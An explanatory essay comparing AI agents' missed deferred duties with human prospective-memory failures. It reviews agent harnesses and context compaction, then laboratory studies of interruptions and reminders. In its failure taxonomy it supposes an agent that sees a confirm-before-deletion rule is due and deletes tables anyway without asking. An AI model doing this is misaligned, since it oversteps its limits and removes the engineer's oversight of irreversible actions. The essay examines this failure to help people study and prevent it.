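# Do AI agents forget deferred safety duties as people forget delayed intentions, and do reminders help?

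## What deferred safety duties and delayed intentions are

Prospective memory is remembering to carry out an intended action later without being prompted, such as taking a pill at nine in the evening or passing on a message when a colleague comes back from lunch. AI agents now face a comparable demand. An agent is a language model that works through many steps by calling tools such as a file editor or an email client. The person who gives it a long job may add a deferred duty, which is an instruction to confirm, report or check in once some later condition holds. A result from 2004 is the reason to ask whether agents miss these duties as people forget delayed intentions, and whether reminders help. The psychologist Mark McDaniel and colleagues found that people who had to hold an intention for only a few seconds forgot it more often after an interruption, and that a small on-screen reminder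 removed the effect.

The answer matters because a deferred duty often takes the place of human supervision. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, and with its developer interface. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without manual approval about 20% of the time; by 750 sessions, the figure was above 40%. On the developer interface, humans were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls in the simplest tasks but 67% in complex ones, partly, Anthropic suggests, because approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. More then depends on the agent stopping on its own. When Claude Code did so, 11% of the time it was to get approval or confirmation, but that figure doesn't measure whether it stopped at the right moments. Only 0.8% of actions appeared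 irreversible, by Claude's own classification, though at that average rate a run of 500 actions would include about four.

Unattended runs are also getting longer. In the same study, the median stretch of work by Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, while the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Later reports describe much longer runs. In June 2026, Anthropic described "over a week of largely autonomous work" in genomics by its model Claude Mythos 5. *Harness-of-Harness* (Hu, 2026) reported that coding agents built a first-person-shooter game over several days and more than 70 rounds of planning, coding and testing, with no human intervention. In November, *Cette IA a créé un tout nouveau système d'exploitation en 8 jours* (Rakt, 2026) reported that Anthropic's newest Claude model had built an operating system in eight days.

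These are showcase projects, and most use is far shorter, but ordinary requests are growing too. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work. Over roughly the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. This measures the size of the job, and an agent may finish it in much less time. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, also measures task difficulty in human hours in its widely cited series *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR expressly denies that this "time horizon" is the time an agent can act alone.

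Some jobs are long mainly because the agent has to wait. Prakash (2026), in *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*, gives the example of an agent that orders parts for a manufacturer. The agent collects quotes, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order and then waits three weeks for the goods. A duty in such a job has to last while the agent waits as well as while it works.

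### Prospective and retrospective memory

Retrospective memory is recalling past content, such as what an instruction said, when someone asks for it. Prospective memory needs some of this, since a person who cannot recall what she meant to do cannot do it. But prospective memory can fail even when retrospective memory works. Someone can walk past the postbox with a letter in her bag, yet say at once that she had meant to post it when asked five minutes later. Neuropsychologists have described patients with poor prospective memory but intact retrospective memory.

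*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) applies this distinction to agents. It tests whether an agent in a simulated week acts on earlier intentions while doing other things, and it separates what the agent remembers from when it acts. The paper cites research on people to show why the subject matters. Forgotten cockpit actions have contributed to a substantial share of major airline accidents, and one older estimate attributes about half of everyday forgetting to failures of prospective memory.

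Psychologists divide delayed intentions by what makes them due. An event-based intention falls due when something happens, and a time-based one falls due at a certain hour or after a certain interval. Two of Liu and Gabriel's examples are "Book the appointment when a slot opens in the portal" and "Take asthma medication at 21:00". An event can itself remind the person of the intention, as seeing a postbox reminds someone to post a letter, but usually nothing signals that it is nine o'clock, so the person has to keep checking the clock. Some events also have to be checked for. Nobody sees that a slot has opened without opening the portal, so in PM-Bench the agent has to query the portal just as it has to query the clock.

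Intentions also differ in how often they apply. In *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents*, Bei, Liu and colleagues (2026) mark each intention in their memory system as one-off or recurring. A one-off intention ends once the agent has acted on it, while a recurring one stays pending for the next occasion. The researchers also show how easily an agent can recall an intention before it is time to act. In their example, a user asks an agent to share some slides after approval. A later discussion of revisions may well remind the agent of the request, but sending the slides then would be a mistake. The request becomes due when the approval notice arrives, even if nobody repeats it.

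### What happens inside a long run

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. To turn it into an agent, a developer adds a harness (some papers call it a scaffold), the software that runs the model's tools and controls what text the model sees. At each step, the harness sends the model the instructions, the job and a record of what has happened so far. The model writes a reply, which may contain a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to run a command, read a file or send a message. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the record and sends the whole text back for the next step. According to Prakash, this loop underlies most agents, including coding agents such as Claude Code and personal assistants such as OpenClaw.

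In the plain version of this loop, only that text and whatever the agent has saved in files pass from one step to the next. The text must also fit in the context window, which is the most text a model can read at one step. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested models with windows of 400,000 and one million tokens. They note that runs of some current software and research tests average several hundred thousand tokens each, which is more than many models can hold.

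When the record nears the limit, usually at 90 to 95% of the window, the harness makes room by compaction, which replaces the earlier context with a shorter version. In the common form that Salle and colleagues describe, the harness asks the model to summarise its work so far and discards the old record. It then starts a fresh context with the summary, the developer's standing instructions and a request to continue. Some harnesses keep the most recent exchanges word for word, and some also clear out old tool results.

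Whether a duty survives compaction depends on where it is written down. Code saved to disk is still there afterward, and the agent can reopen the file. An instruction that the user typed at the start of the job may exist only in the context, in which case it survives only if the summary restates it. Salle and colleagues found that summaries often fail to do this. Retention means that an instruction is still present in the context after compaction.

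### Three duties in one overnight job

Suppose an engineer leaves an agent to move a company's customer records from an old database to a new one between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. The work is divided into stages, each with its own backups. The engineer writes at the start of the instructions that the agent must ask before deleting any table, report any failed backup when the stage ends, and check in every two hours. She then goes to bed, leaving her phone on so the agent can reach her.

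The arrangement is realistic. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026), the head of research at Cognition, a company whose agent Devin migrates code, says Claude Fable 5 was the first Claude model he would trust to leave running overnight. The piece is a customer story and therefore partly an advertisement.

Each of the engineer's instructions has content (what the duty covers), a trigger (the event or time at which it falls due) and an action (what the agent then has to do). Liu and Gabriel define PM-Bench tasks in nearly the same way, with a label, a trigger condition and an action.

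| Duty | Content | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm before an act | No table goes without the engineer's approval | A deletion is the agent's next step | Ask, and hold the deletion until she answers |
| Report after an event | She must learn of every failed backup | A stage with a failed backup ends | Send a report that names the backup |
| Check in at intervals | She must be able to follow the run | Two hours have passed since the last check-in | Send a short status message |

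The duty to confirm is event-based, but the event is the agent's own next action. The agent gets no outside message to prompt it, so the only cue is in the plan or command it is producing. It has to ask before the command takes effect, because asking about a table that has already been deleted doesn't help the engineer.

The duty to report a failed backup arises when the backup fails, but the agent must wait until the stage ends to carry it out. Suppose a backup fails at 1:10 and the stage ends at 2:30. For those eighty minutes the agent keeps copying tables and fixing errors, and the harness may compact the context. At 2:30 the agent needs both the rule and the fact that the backup failed, and it can lose either one without losing the other. Of the three duties, this one is closest to the delayed-execute task that McDaniel and colleagues gave their participants, in which a signal calls for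 an action that must wait until the current task ends. A late report is still useful, but less so with each stage the agent builds on the missing backup.

Checking in is time-based and recurring, due at midnight, two, four and six. A language model has no clock, so the time appears in its context only if the harness adds it or the agent runs a command that returns it. A single tool call, such as copying a very large table, can also run past two o'clock while the model receives no input. Some harnesses therefore send a heartbeat, a periodic prompt to consider checking for pending matters. The tool calls that Anthropic rated highest for autonomy included a group that monitored computer systems during heartbeat checks.

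Following Liu and Gabriel, let X(t) be the duties pending at step t. The due set D(t) contains the duties in X(t) that are still valid and whose trigger condition holds at that step. If A(t) is the set of duties the agent acts on, a miss is a duty in D(t) but not in A(t), and a false alarm is a duty in A(t) but not in D(t). When the agent is about to delete the old orders table, D(t) contains the duty to confirm. When it is only reading that table, D(t) does not contain that duty, so asking for permission would be a false alarm. False alarms matter because an engineer whose phone wakes her forty times over harmless reads may approve the next request without looking. A later instruction can also limit where a duty is valid. If she writes at eleven that the agent may delete the temporary tables without asking, the duty to confirm still stands but no longer covers those tables.

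### Where a duty can fail

Bei and colleagues build on work from 2002 in which the psychologist Matthias Kliegel and colleagues divided people's prospective remembering into forming an intention, retaining it, initiating it at the right moment and executing it. In the database example, the engineer forms the intention and the harness writes it into the context, so failures usually happen after that. The duty can then fail at four stages, which only loosely match the human phases.

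The duty may drop out of the context. At half past midnight the harness compacts the record into a summary that lists the tables already copied, the errors already fixed and the next steps, but omits the rule about asking before deletions. The model then has no access to the rule unless somebody restores it or the agent finds a copy in a file.

A duty that is still in the context may have no effect on what the model does. For example, the engineer's rule is at the top of the context and the next step is plainly a deletion, but the model issues the command as if she had never written the rule.

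The agent can also fail to notice the trigger. It may have all three duties on its to-do list and still send no report, because the line recording the failed backup was one of several thousand lines of output and the agent continued as if the stage had ended cleanly. It misses a check-in in the same way when nothing shows it the time.

Finally, the agent may notice that a duty is due and disregard it. In its written reasoning, the agent mentions the rule and the coming deletion, then concludes that the tables are probably empty and that the engineer would rather sleep. This need not be malicious, since the agent may be weighing the rule against another instruction, such as the six o'clock deadline. But this failure differs in kind from the other three, and a reminder that repeats the rule would give the agent no new information.

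"Forgetting" here means only that the engineer gave the duty, it fell due, and the agent did not act. The word does not assume that an agent has a memory like a person's. Agents are easier to study than people in one respect, because a researcher with the full record of a run can check whether the instruction was still in the context when the duty fell due, whereas a psychologist has to infer what a participant still had in mind. The other three stages are harder to separate, because a failure at any of them can look the same in the list of actions, as a deletion with no question before it.

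## How interruptions and a reminder affected people's delayed intentions

In the overnight database job, the agent has to hold its report of a failed backup until the stage ends. Air traffic controllers also have to delay actions, though for much less time. In *Delaying Execution of Intentions*, McDaniel, Einstein and colleagues (2004) describe a friend who was flying a light aircraft on instruments while a controller guided him toward the runway. Just when the controller would normally have cleared him to turn onto the final approach, another aircraft declared an emergency. The controller dealt with the emergency and forgot to clear the turn, so the light aircraft kept heading across its course line toward mountains.

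NASA, the US space agency, paid for the research with cases like this in mind. In most laboratory studies of prospective memory at the time, people could act as soon as they saw the cue, for instance by pressing a key whenever a certain word appeared. In the delayed-execute task, the cue is hard to miss and the person thinks of the action at once, but then has to wait some seconds before acting. The experiments measure how often people still carry out the action after that wait.

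### One trial, second by second

Each participant worked alone at a computer on a series of one-minute tasks, such as trivia questions, sums, synonyms and ratings of how pleasant a word was. A new item appeared every five seconds. After twelve items the task changed, and a heading at the top of the screen named the new one. During eight of the tasks, the whole screen turned red for one second. Participants had been instructed to press the slash key after seeing a red screen, but only once the next task had begun.

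Suppose a participant is working on synonyms. She answers four items in 20 seconds, and the screen flashes red. She answers two more, and then the message "GO TO FOLDER" fills the screen. She opens a paper folder beside the keyboard and starts marking pairs of line drawings as the same or different, while keeping an eye on the screen. Ten seconds later the synonyms come back, and she answers another four. When the heading changes to trivia, she has to press the slash key. The researchers counted a press only if it came within the first five seconds of the new task, but 98% of all presses did, and counting the whole minute didn't change the results.

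The folder replaced some synonym items, so 40 seconds passed between the red screen and the change of task with or without it. The instructions made clear that going to the folder did not count as a change of task. Participants had to keep their non-dominant hand in their lap so that they could not rest it over the slash key as a reminder to themselves.

### Waiting alone did little harm

For the first experiment, McDaniel and colleagues recruited 40 students at Furman University. Each student went through four kinds of wait twice: 5 seconds, 15 seconds, 40 seconds, and 40 seconds that included the folder task. The folder task lasted 10 seconds for half of the students and 20 seconds for the others. To make the session more like a demanding job, the researchers also had the students listen for pairs of odd digits during 16 of the 36 minutes, but never while they were waiting to press a key.

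The table gives the share of key presses that students remembered to make, along with the results of the second experiment, which used a 15-second interruption.

| Group | 5 s | 15 s | 40 s | 40 s with interruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, 10 s interruption | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Experiment 1, 20 s interruption | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Experiment 2, no reminder | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
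| Experiment 2, blue dot | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

The length of the wait did not significantly affect how well students remembered, and they did about as well after 40 seconds as after 5. People expect to remember less well after a longer wait. The researchers asked 34 other students to imagine an exam in which they think of a point to add to an earlier answer but want to finish the current one first. On average, they put their chance of remembering at 90% if finishing took 5 seconds, 79% if it took 15 and 63% if it took 40.

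Across both groups, success after a 40-second wait fell from 0.85 to 0.66 when the folder task interrupted the wait, with students missing 27 of 80 key presses instead of 12. Chance would produce a drop this large less than one time in a hundred. The length of the interruption didn't matter much. Success fell by 0.20 in the group with the 10-second folder task and by 0.17 in the group with the 20-second one.

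At the end of the session, the researchers asked the students to write down what they were supposed to do after a red screen, and when. All 40 knew, which is the main reason to treat the misses as failures of prospective memory rather than confusion about the rules.

However, the experiment can't show whether the interruption disturbed students' memory of the rule or of the red screen. To press the key at the right moment, a student had to remember both the rule and that a red screen had appeared during the current minute. The questionnaire half an hour later tested only the rule, so a student who came back from the folder with no thought of the red screen would still have given a perfect answer.

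### The blue dot

In the second experiment, McDaniel and colleagues tested a reminder with 48 students at the University of New Mexico, using nearly the same task but without the digit listening. For half of the students, a blue dot slightly less than a centimetre across appeared in the lower right-hand corner of the screen as the red screen went off. It stayed there through the rest of the wait, including the folder message, and disappeared at the second question of the next task. The experimenter explained beforehand that the dot would help them remember the slash key but would not show them when to press it.

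Without the dot, the interruption lowered success from 0.94 to 0.79. With the dot, success went from 0.94 to 0.96, so the interruption did no measurable harm.

The relevant test is whether the interruption's effect differed between the groups, which is called an interaction. A significant drop in one group but not the other isn't enough, since two groups can fall on either side of a threshold while hardly differing. The result for the interaction was F(1,46) = 5.15. F compares the size of the difference with the ordinary variation among participants, and the numbers in brackets reflect how many groups and people were tested. With these numbers, F would exceed about 4.05 only 5% of the time if the dot made no difference to the effect of interruptions, so the result passes the usual threshold, though not by a wide margin.

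The dot carried very little information. It was on for the whole wait, so a student who pressed the key as soon as she noticed it would have been wrong every time. She still had to recognise the change of task and recall which key to press. But the dot came on only after a red screen, so it showed that a key press was pending, which is the fact that the questionnaire did not test. It was also still visible when the task changed and she had to act. The experiment doesn't separate these two advantages. A dot that went off just before the change of task might have worked less well.

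The dot also didn't seem to work by making people rehearse more. If students had used it as a prompt to keep repeating "slash key" to themselves, they should have completed fewer line drawings during the interruption, but they completed slightly more (17.1 on average, against 16.7 without the dot). Students with the dot reported rehearsing a little more than the others, but the difference was not significant. The drawing counts also indicate that the reminder didn't interfere with the interrupting task, so the researchers concluded that it had no apparent downside.

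### How much the two experiments can bear

Each student met each kind of wait only twice, so an individual score could only be 0, 0.5 or 1. In the second experiment, the 24 students without the dot missed 10 of their 48 interrupted key presses, and the 24 with the dot missed 2, a difference of only eight. A rough calculation from the published means and spreads puts the dot's benefit after an interruption at 0.17, with a range of 0.02 to 0.31. This is good evidence that the dot helped, but the size of the benefit remains uncertain.

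Students without the dot already remembered 94% of the time after an uninterrupted 40-second wait, so a reminder could hardly improve their scores. The experiment therefore can't show whether the dot helps only after interruptions or would also help in a harder task without them. The finding of "no measurable harm" also doesn't rule out a small effect that 48 key presses would not reveal.

The participants were also a narrow group. They were university students, and for the second experiment the researchers admitted only people who scored at least 13 on a test of working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while doing something else. In earlier work, they had noticed that low scorers tended to ignore the instruction to wait and pressed the key as soon as they saw red. Pressing early is a different error from forgetting to press, so excluding these people made the study a cleaner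 test of forgetting. But the experiment doesn't show whether a blue dot helps people who have trouble waiting. It might even encourage them to press early, and the published scores wouldn't show this because they count only presses after the change of task.

The paper's table for the first experiment also appears to contain a labelling mistake. It lists "standard deviations", which measure how much individual scores differ, of 0.05 to 0.07. Each student could score only 0, 0.5 or 1, so for 20 students to average 0.60, the standard deviation must be at least 0.20, which happens when 16 students score 0.5 and four score 1. The listed numbers are probably standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of the average and are smaller by a factor of the square root of 20. Converting 0.07 back gives a standard deviation of about 0.31, close to the 0.33 that the paper reports for the interrupted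 group without a reminder in the second experiment. The significance tests also fit this larger spread.

None of this is enough on its own to cast doubt on the interruption effect, which appeared in both experiments, at two universities and with three lengths of interruption. The effect had also appeared in earlier research.

### The 2003 experiments and two strategies that failed

A year earlier, Einstein, McDaniel and colleagues had introduced the red-screen task in *Forgetting of Intentions in Demanding Situations Is Rapid*, which compared people under lighter and heavier demands. Of 40 students, half also had to listen for consecutive odd digits while they waited to press a key. When they weren't interrupted, these students remembered the key press 76% of the time, against 92% for the other students. Again, the length of the wait, from 5 to 40 seconds, made no significant difference.

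During some of the 40-second waits, the researchers added a 15-second trip to the folder. Success fell from 0.90 to 0.58 among students without the listening task, the largest interruption effect in any of these experiments, but only from 0.75 to 0.70 among those who were listening for digits. After an interruption, the busier students even did better than the others, which any explanation of the effect has to account for. (The paper also gives overall averages of 0.80 without an interruption and 0.55 with one, but these don't match the group figures, which average about 0.83 and 0.64.)

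Einstein and colleagues then tested whether rehearsing an intention helps people remember it. In their second experiment, all 40 students had to hold six digits in memory during the wait. The researchers warned half of them that it is hard to keep an intention in mind and told them to keep repeating the phrase "task change—press key". These students reported rehearsing more, but they remembered to press the key 76% of the time, compared with 84% for the students who weren't given this advice.

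The third experiment, with 48 students, tested a planning technique called an implementation intention, in which a person decides in advance which specific situation will prompt an action. Psychologists had found it effective for everyday goals such as taking vitamins. The red screen now stayed on for six seconds, and students in the planning group used the time to picture the task changing and themselves pressing the key right afterward. This made no difference either, as the planning group succeeded 81% of the time and the other students 85%.

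These experiments could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers calculated that they had only a 33% chance of detecting a medium-sized benefit from rehearsal and a 39% chance of detecting one from planning, and they asked readers to treat the results with caution. The second and third experiments also contained no interruptions, so although neither strategy clearly helped busy people, the results don't show whether the strategies would help people interrupted by a trip to the folder. McDaniel and colleagues chose an external signal for their 2004 study partly because of these results and partly because they doubted that anyone could rehearse while doing an unrelated task.

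Some participants came up with external signals themselves. In pilot work for the 2003 study, some people crossed their fingers whenever they saw a red screen and kept them crossed until they could press the key. The researchers wanted to measure unaided memory, so they then gave participants something to do with their hands.

### Later studies of interrupted intentions

Later researchers mostly changed the task, so they tested how far the effect extends. The closest match to the 2004 pattern came from an online game in Gilbert (2014), *Strategic offloading of delayed intentions into the external environment*. Players dragged ten numbered circles, in order, to the bottom of a box. One or three of the circles had to go to a different side, and players had to remember this until each circle's turn came. Half of the players also had to answer an arithmetic question during the task.

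In the version that tested unaided memory, with 100 adults aged 18 to 59, players who faced the arithmetic question sent significantly fewer of the special circles to the right side. A separate group of 100 could set their own reminders by moving a special circle toward its destination in advance, and the interruption had no significant effect on their accuracy. The interruption's effect differed significantly between the two versions. A second laboratory, using a different task and a wider range of ages, has therefore also found a harmful effect of interruptions that disappears when people have a reminder. Unlike the earlier design, Gilbert's interruption also made the wait longer, from about 7 seconds to about 12 in the unaided version. The longer wait probably doesn't explain the result, because the length of the wait mattered little in the red-screen task, but it remains a possible explanation.

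Finstad, Bink and colleagues (2006), in *Breaks and Task Switches in Prospective Memory*, tested whether a short rest helps people remember delayed intentions. It seems like it should, because a rest gives people time to go over what they still intend to do. Participants judged words for about half an hour and had to press a key whenever one of four target words appeared. Some worked without a pause, while others saw the message "Take a brief rest break" for 10 seconds after every 40 items. Some also switched to a new kind of judgment from time to time.

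Breaks made people less likely to act on their delayed intentions. In an experiment with 64 students, those who did the same task throughout responded to 59% of the target words without breaks and 39% with them. Students who had both breaks and task switches responded to 30%. When the experiment was repeated with 87 students at another university, all of whom could identify the target words afterward, response rates were higher but followed the same pattern. Students responded to 84% of the targets with neither breaks nor switches, 76% with either one, and 60% with both. In a further experiment, a reminder shown during the break raised the response rate from 60% to 75%, so the students had evidently not been using the free time to remind themselves.

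Interruptions don't always hurt, though. Dismukes (2010), in *Remembrance of Things Future*, a review of the field, contrasts the results of Finstad and colleagues (2006) with a study from 2000 in which breaks and changes of task improved prospective memory. The breaks in the 2000 study came before any target could appear, while those in the 2006 study came in the middle of the task, when a target might appear at any time. Dismukes suggests that people may divide their attention differently in the two situations. McDaniel and colleagues also mention a 1997 experiment in which interrupting people at the moment of the cue improved their performance, perhaps because they were no longer absorbed in a task when they needed to act. In the red-screen experiments, the folder always came about ten seconds after the red screen and was over well before the change of task, so interruptions at other points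 may not have the same effect.

An interruption can also create an intention, because the person now has to remember to return to the interrupted task. *Interruptions create prospective memory tasks* (Dodhia and Dismukes, 2009) studied this using a design presented earlier at a conference in *A Task Interrupted Becomes a Prospective Memory Task* (Dodhia and Dismukes, 2005). Students answered 20 blocks of questions, and a different block suddenly interrupted five of the blocks. When the interrupting block ended, the computer moved on to something new after 2.5 seconds, and students had to remember to press the back-arrow key to return to the unfinished block. Pilots face this kind of sequence when a radio call interrupts a checklist and the next job is waiting as soon as the call ends.

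Students often failed to return to the interrupted task. They returned more reliably if they had a few seconds' pause before the interruption, even with a blank screen, if they got a reminder when it began, or if a message marked its end. The benefit of a blank pause suggests that people sometimes fail because the interruption takes their attention before they form a clear intention to return. This can't fully explain the results of the red-screen task, where participants had ten seconds between the cue and the folder. The study also doesn't measure the effect of interruptions themselves, because it had no uninterrupted condition for comparison. It is more useful as evidence about what helps people resume than as a replication of the 2004 result.

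The clearest evidence against a general interruption effect comes from a more realistic task in *Prospective Memory Performance in Simulated Air Traffic Control* (Wilson, Strickland and colleagues, 2019), where people managed simulated air traffic and had to remember to perform deferred tasks. Interruptions affected neither the speed nor the accuracy of the deferred task, but longer waits made people more likely to forget it. Both results are the reverse of the 2004 pattern. The researchers propose that intentions can withstand interruptions when the surroundings provide cues and let people rely less on memory. A controller's display keeps showing the aircraft that needs attention, whereas a synonym question shows nothing related to the red screen that came before it.

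This explanation fits the blue dot well, since the dot marked the pending action on a screen that otherwise showed no sign of it. But the explanation was proposed after the result, and an earlier air traffic study by Wilson and others had found that interruptions could impair deferred tasks. Neither the simulation nor the laboratory tasks show how professionals would perform. In PsyPost's *Study shows how interruptions could screw up the prospective memory*, Wilson warns that the participants in the earlier study were students with limited training and that expert controllers would be far less likely to forget as often.

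The evidence about longer waits is also mixed. Dismukes lists studies that found no difference between one and five minutes, between 15 and 30 minutes, or between ten minutes and two weeks, but also one in which people got worse within three minutes if they had something demanding to do. The flat results from 5 to 40 seconds cover only that range and that task, so they don't show that time never matters.

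### Why an interruption might make people forget

McDaniel and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that moving to the folder and back takes mental effort, which may leave too little for keeping the intention ready. In 2003, Einstein and colleagues had found signs that keeping an intention ready takes effort. Students answered 55% of the category questions in the ongoing task correctly when a key press was pending, compared with 62% when nothing was pending. In a second experiment, the figures were 62% and 71%. The switching account also explains why a 20-second interruption did no more harm than a 10-second one, since both involve switching away and back once.

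The other explanation is that an interruption releases tension. According to an old idea in psychology, a person feels tension about an unfinished task until she has done it. If she feels only a vague sense of having something to do, then doing something else, such as comparing line drawings, might relieve it by mistake. This would also make the length of the interruption unimportant. But it doesn't easily explain the effect of rest breaks, because a student who stares at a blank message for ten seconds has done nothing that could relieve the tension, and she still forgets more.

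Perhaps the most obvious explanation is that interruptions stop people from repeating the intention to themselves, so it fades. Some direct evidence supports this. *Prospective memory in dynamic environments* (Stone, Dismukes and Remington, 2001) describes an experiment in which people did a task resembling air traffic control, and some had to repeat aloud a text they were hearing. This made them more likely to forget instructions they had to carry out later, presumably because they could no longer repeat the instructions silently. In the 2003 study, 75% of the students without the listening task said that they had tried to rehearse, compared with 40% of those who had to listen for digits, which matches the difference in how well they remembered.

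But several results don't fit the idea that interruptions cause forgetting by blocking rehearsal. An interruption twice as long should block twice as much rehearsal, but people did no worse after one. A rest break leaves people free to rehearse, yet they did worse after one. Students told to rehearse did so but gained nothing, and the blue dot helped without significantly increasing rehearsal. People probably do rehearse, and it may well help them in easy conditions, but losing the chance to rehearse doesn't seem to be the main reason they forget after an interruption.

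Einstein and colleagues had suggested instead that when a person turns to the folder, she may set aside everything connected with the previous task, including the pending key press. When she comes back, the synonym questions on the screen prompt her to resume answering them, but nothing there reminds her of the slash key, so she continues the task without remembering the key press. Finstad and colleagues use the same idea to explain why rest breaks hurt. They argue that people really do rest during the break, and that the intention is then harder to restart than the ongoing task because the task's materials don't remind them of it.

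This account explains the puzzling 2003 result better than the others do. The digits continued during the trip to the folder, so students who were listening for them never completely left their earlier situation and had less to restart afterward. The account also gives the blue dot a clear role, since the dot was part of what students saw when they returned. It also fits the air traffic simulation, where the display itself may have reminded people of the deferred task.

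The account fits the data partly because the researchers proposed it after seeing them. The rest-break experiments also used a different task, in which people could respond to a target immediately. Switching between tasks may still contribute to forgetting. McDaniel and colleagues proposed varying the number of switches within a single wait, and comparing interruptions in which people finish something with interruptions in which they don't. Each additional switch should make forgetting more likely if switching causes it, whereas finishing should make a difference if released tension is the cause.

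## When reminders work and fail for people

The blue dot worked in one experiment with 48 students, but other reminders have failed in similar settings. McDaniel and colleagues mention a 1995 air traffic control simulation in which a cue for a pending action stayed on the screen for most of the session and did not help. They suggest that a reminder has to be rare enough to stand out, and their dot was on the screen for 4 minutes out of 32.

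This was only a suggestion, because they didn't vary how often the dot appeared. The 1995 simulation doesn't settle the question either. In *Functions of External Cues in Prospective Memory*, Vortac, Edwards and Manning (1995) studied how a cue helps people. Seeing it during the wait might help them rehearse the action, and seeing it when the wait ends might help them recall what to do. They varied when the cue was visible in two experiments and concluded that it mainly helped people recall the action at the end.

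Later researchers describe the findings differently. Guynn, McDaniel and Einstein (1998), in *Prospective memory*, report that showing the cue continuously during the wait did not help. Peper, Alakbarova and Ball (2022), in *Benefits From Prospective Memory Offloading Depend on Memory Load and Reminder Type*, report that the reminders helped if people could see them when they had to act, even if they had been visible all along. The second account agrees better with the 1995 conclusion. If it is right, the cue that failed probably did so because it was missing when people had to act, not because it had been visible for so long beforehand.

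Peper and colleagues' own experiments also count against the idea that a reminder must be rare. Students judged how many syllables words had and also had to respond whenever certain target words appeared. For some students, a reminder stayed at the top of the screen throughout, which improved their prospective memory without making them worse at the syllable task. The reminder helped more with four target words than with one, although in three earlier experiments with longer lists, the size of the benefit had not depended on the number of words.

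Rarity probably matters more for a reminder like the dot, which has no content of its own. A dot that was always on the screen could not have shown whether a key press was pending. A list of target words is still useful if it never changes, because people can check each new word against it, but they may stop looking at it. Peper and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Loft and others as evidence that people get used to a reminder that is always available.

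### What a reminder has to mention

A reminder can refer to the trigger, the action or both. Guynn and colleagues compared these options in four experiments. Participants learned three words and later worked through 100 word puzzles. If one of the three words was the answer to a puzzle, they had to circle it or, in the last experiment, press a key.

The first two experiments, with 32 US Air Force recruits in each, tested a reminder of the trigger alone. Half the recruits saw the message "Remember the three words that you studied at the beginning of the experiment" three times, on average three and a half minutes before a target word. The reminder made no difference. Of the target words they solved, recruits circled 60% with the reminder and 59% without it in one experiment, and 57% with it and 66% without it in the other.

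The remaining experiments compared several messages. The table shows the share of target words that students responded to.

| Reminder | 81 students | 98 students |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Trigger only | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Action only | – | 0.56 |
| Trigger and action | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Trigger and action, plus imagining the act | 0.76 | – |

Among the 81 students, 91% of those who got the combined reminder caught all three words, while 70% of those who got only the trigger reminder caught none. The group without a reminder had only about a dozen students, so its score is imprecise, but the gap between 0.28 and 0.95 is far too large to be due to chance. Asking students to imagine doing the action added no benefit and may have distracted them.

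In the last experiment, all the students given the trigger reminder could list the three words at the end, yet they had responded to only 36% of the words. Guynn and colleagues argue that people store an intention as a link between a trigger and an action, and that a reminder helps by strengthening the link. On this view, a student who has just been thinking about the word "celery" will recognise it in a puzzle but may still not think to press the key.

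The action reminder may have worked mainly because most students who got it also thought about the target words on their own. Of the 25 students, 20 said they had done so, and they responded to 67% of the target words. The five who thought only about the key responded to 14%. Five people are too few to prove much, and the other 20 may simply have been more conscientious.

Other studies differ on whether mentioning the trigger or the action matters more. In Peper and colleagues' fourth experiment, each target word called for typing a different second word. A reminder that listed both words helped, while listing only the targets or only the responses did not. *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools* (Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues, 2022), a review of research on reminders, cites a study suggesting that the trigger may be more useful, the reverse of what Guynn and colleagues found. Mentioning both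 is therefore safer.

### Time to prepare for an interruption

A warning that an interruption is coming can also help, because it gives people a chance to note what they were about to do. *Interruptions, visual cues, and the microstructure of interaction* (Weng, Huber and colleagues, 2017) describes a model of this process that Trafton and colleagues proposed in 2003. When a phone rings, the interruption lag is the time before the person answers it. In that time, she can rehearse the next step of her task or connect it with something she will see when she returns. The resumption lag is the time she needs after the call to get back to the task.

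*Interruptions in the Tower of London Task* (Hodgetts and Jones, 2003) measured how much a few seconds of preparation help people resume an interrupted task. Participants planned a series of moves and then shifted coloured discs between three pegs to match a pattern. On some trials, a short reasoning problem replaced the display after the third move. The 19 students took 2.31 seconds to make the fourth move without an interruption and 6.05 seconds when the problem had appeared immediately. When the display froze for three seconds before the problem appeared, they took 3.77 seconds.

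The pause therefore removed about 60% of the delay in resuming, but it lasted three seconds and saved only 2.3 seconds on the next move. It makes more sense as protection against losing one's place than as a way to save time. The experiment measured only how quickly people resumed a task that was back in front of them, so it doesn't show whether they would have remembered a separate intention. The closest evidence on that point is Dodhia and Dismukes's finding that students returned to an unfinished task more often if they had a pause before the interruption.

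People don't always use the chance to prepare. In a second experiment, Hodgetts and Jones let 27 students choose when to switch to the reasoning problem, and the students resumed no faster than after a sudden interruption. About half the time they switched straight away, on average 1.5 seconds after the button appeared. *The mazing race* describes three experiments with a maze-like decision task, in which time to prepare helped only people who had a clear strategy, since people who don't know what they will do next have little to rehearse.

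### What alerts cost

A reminder that demands a response is itself an interruption. In *Reminders, Alerts and Pop-ups*, Hodgetts and Jones (2007) reviewed their experiments on how such interruptions delay people. Even a pop-up that took about five seconds to answer, asking people to choose a statement that matched their mood, slowed their next move in the disc task. Pop-ups that took about 13 seconds lengthened the delay by roughly another second, but those that took about 20 seconds lengthened it no further. Harder questions also caused longer delays than easy ones that took the same time to answer. Only the first move after the interruption seemed to be slower.

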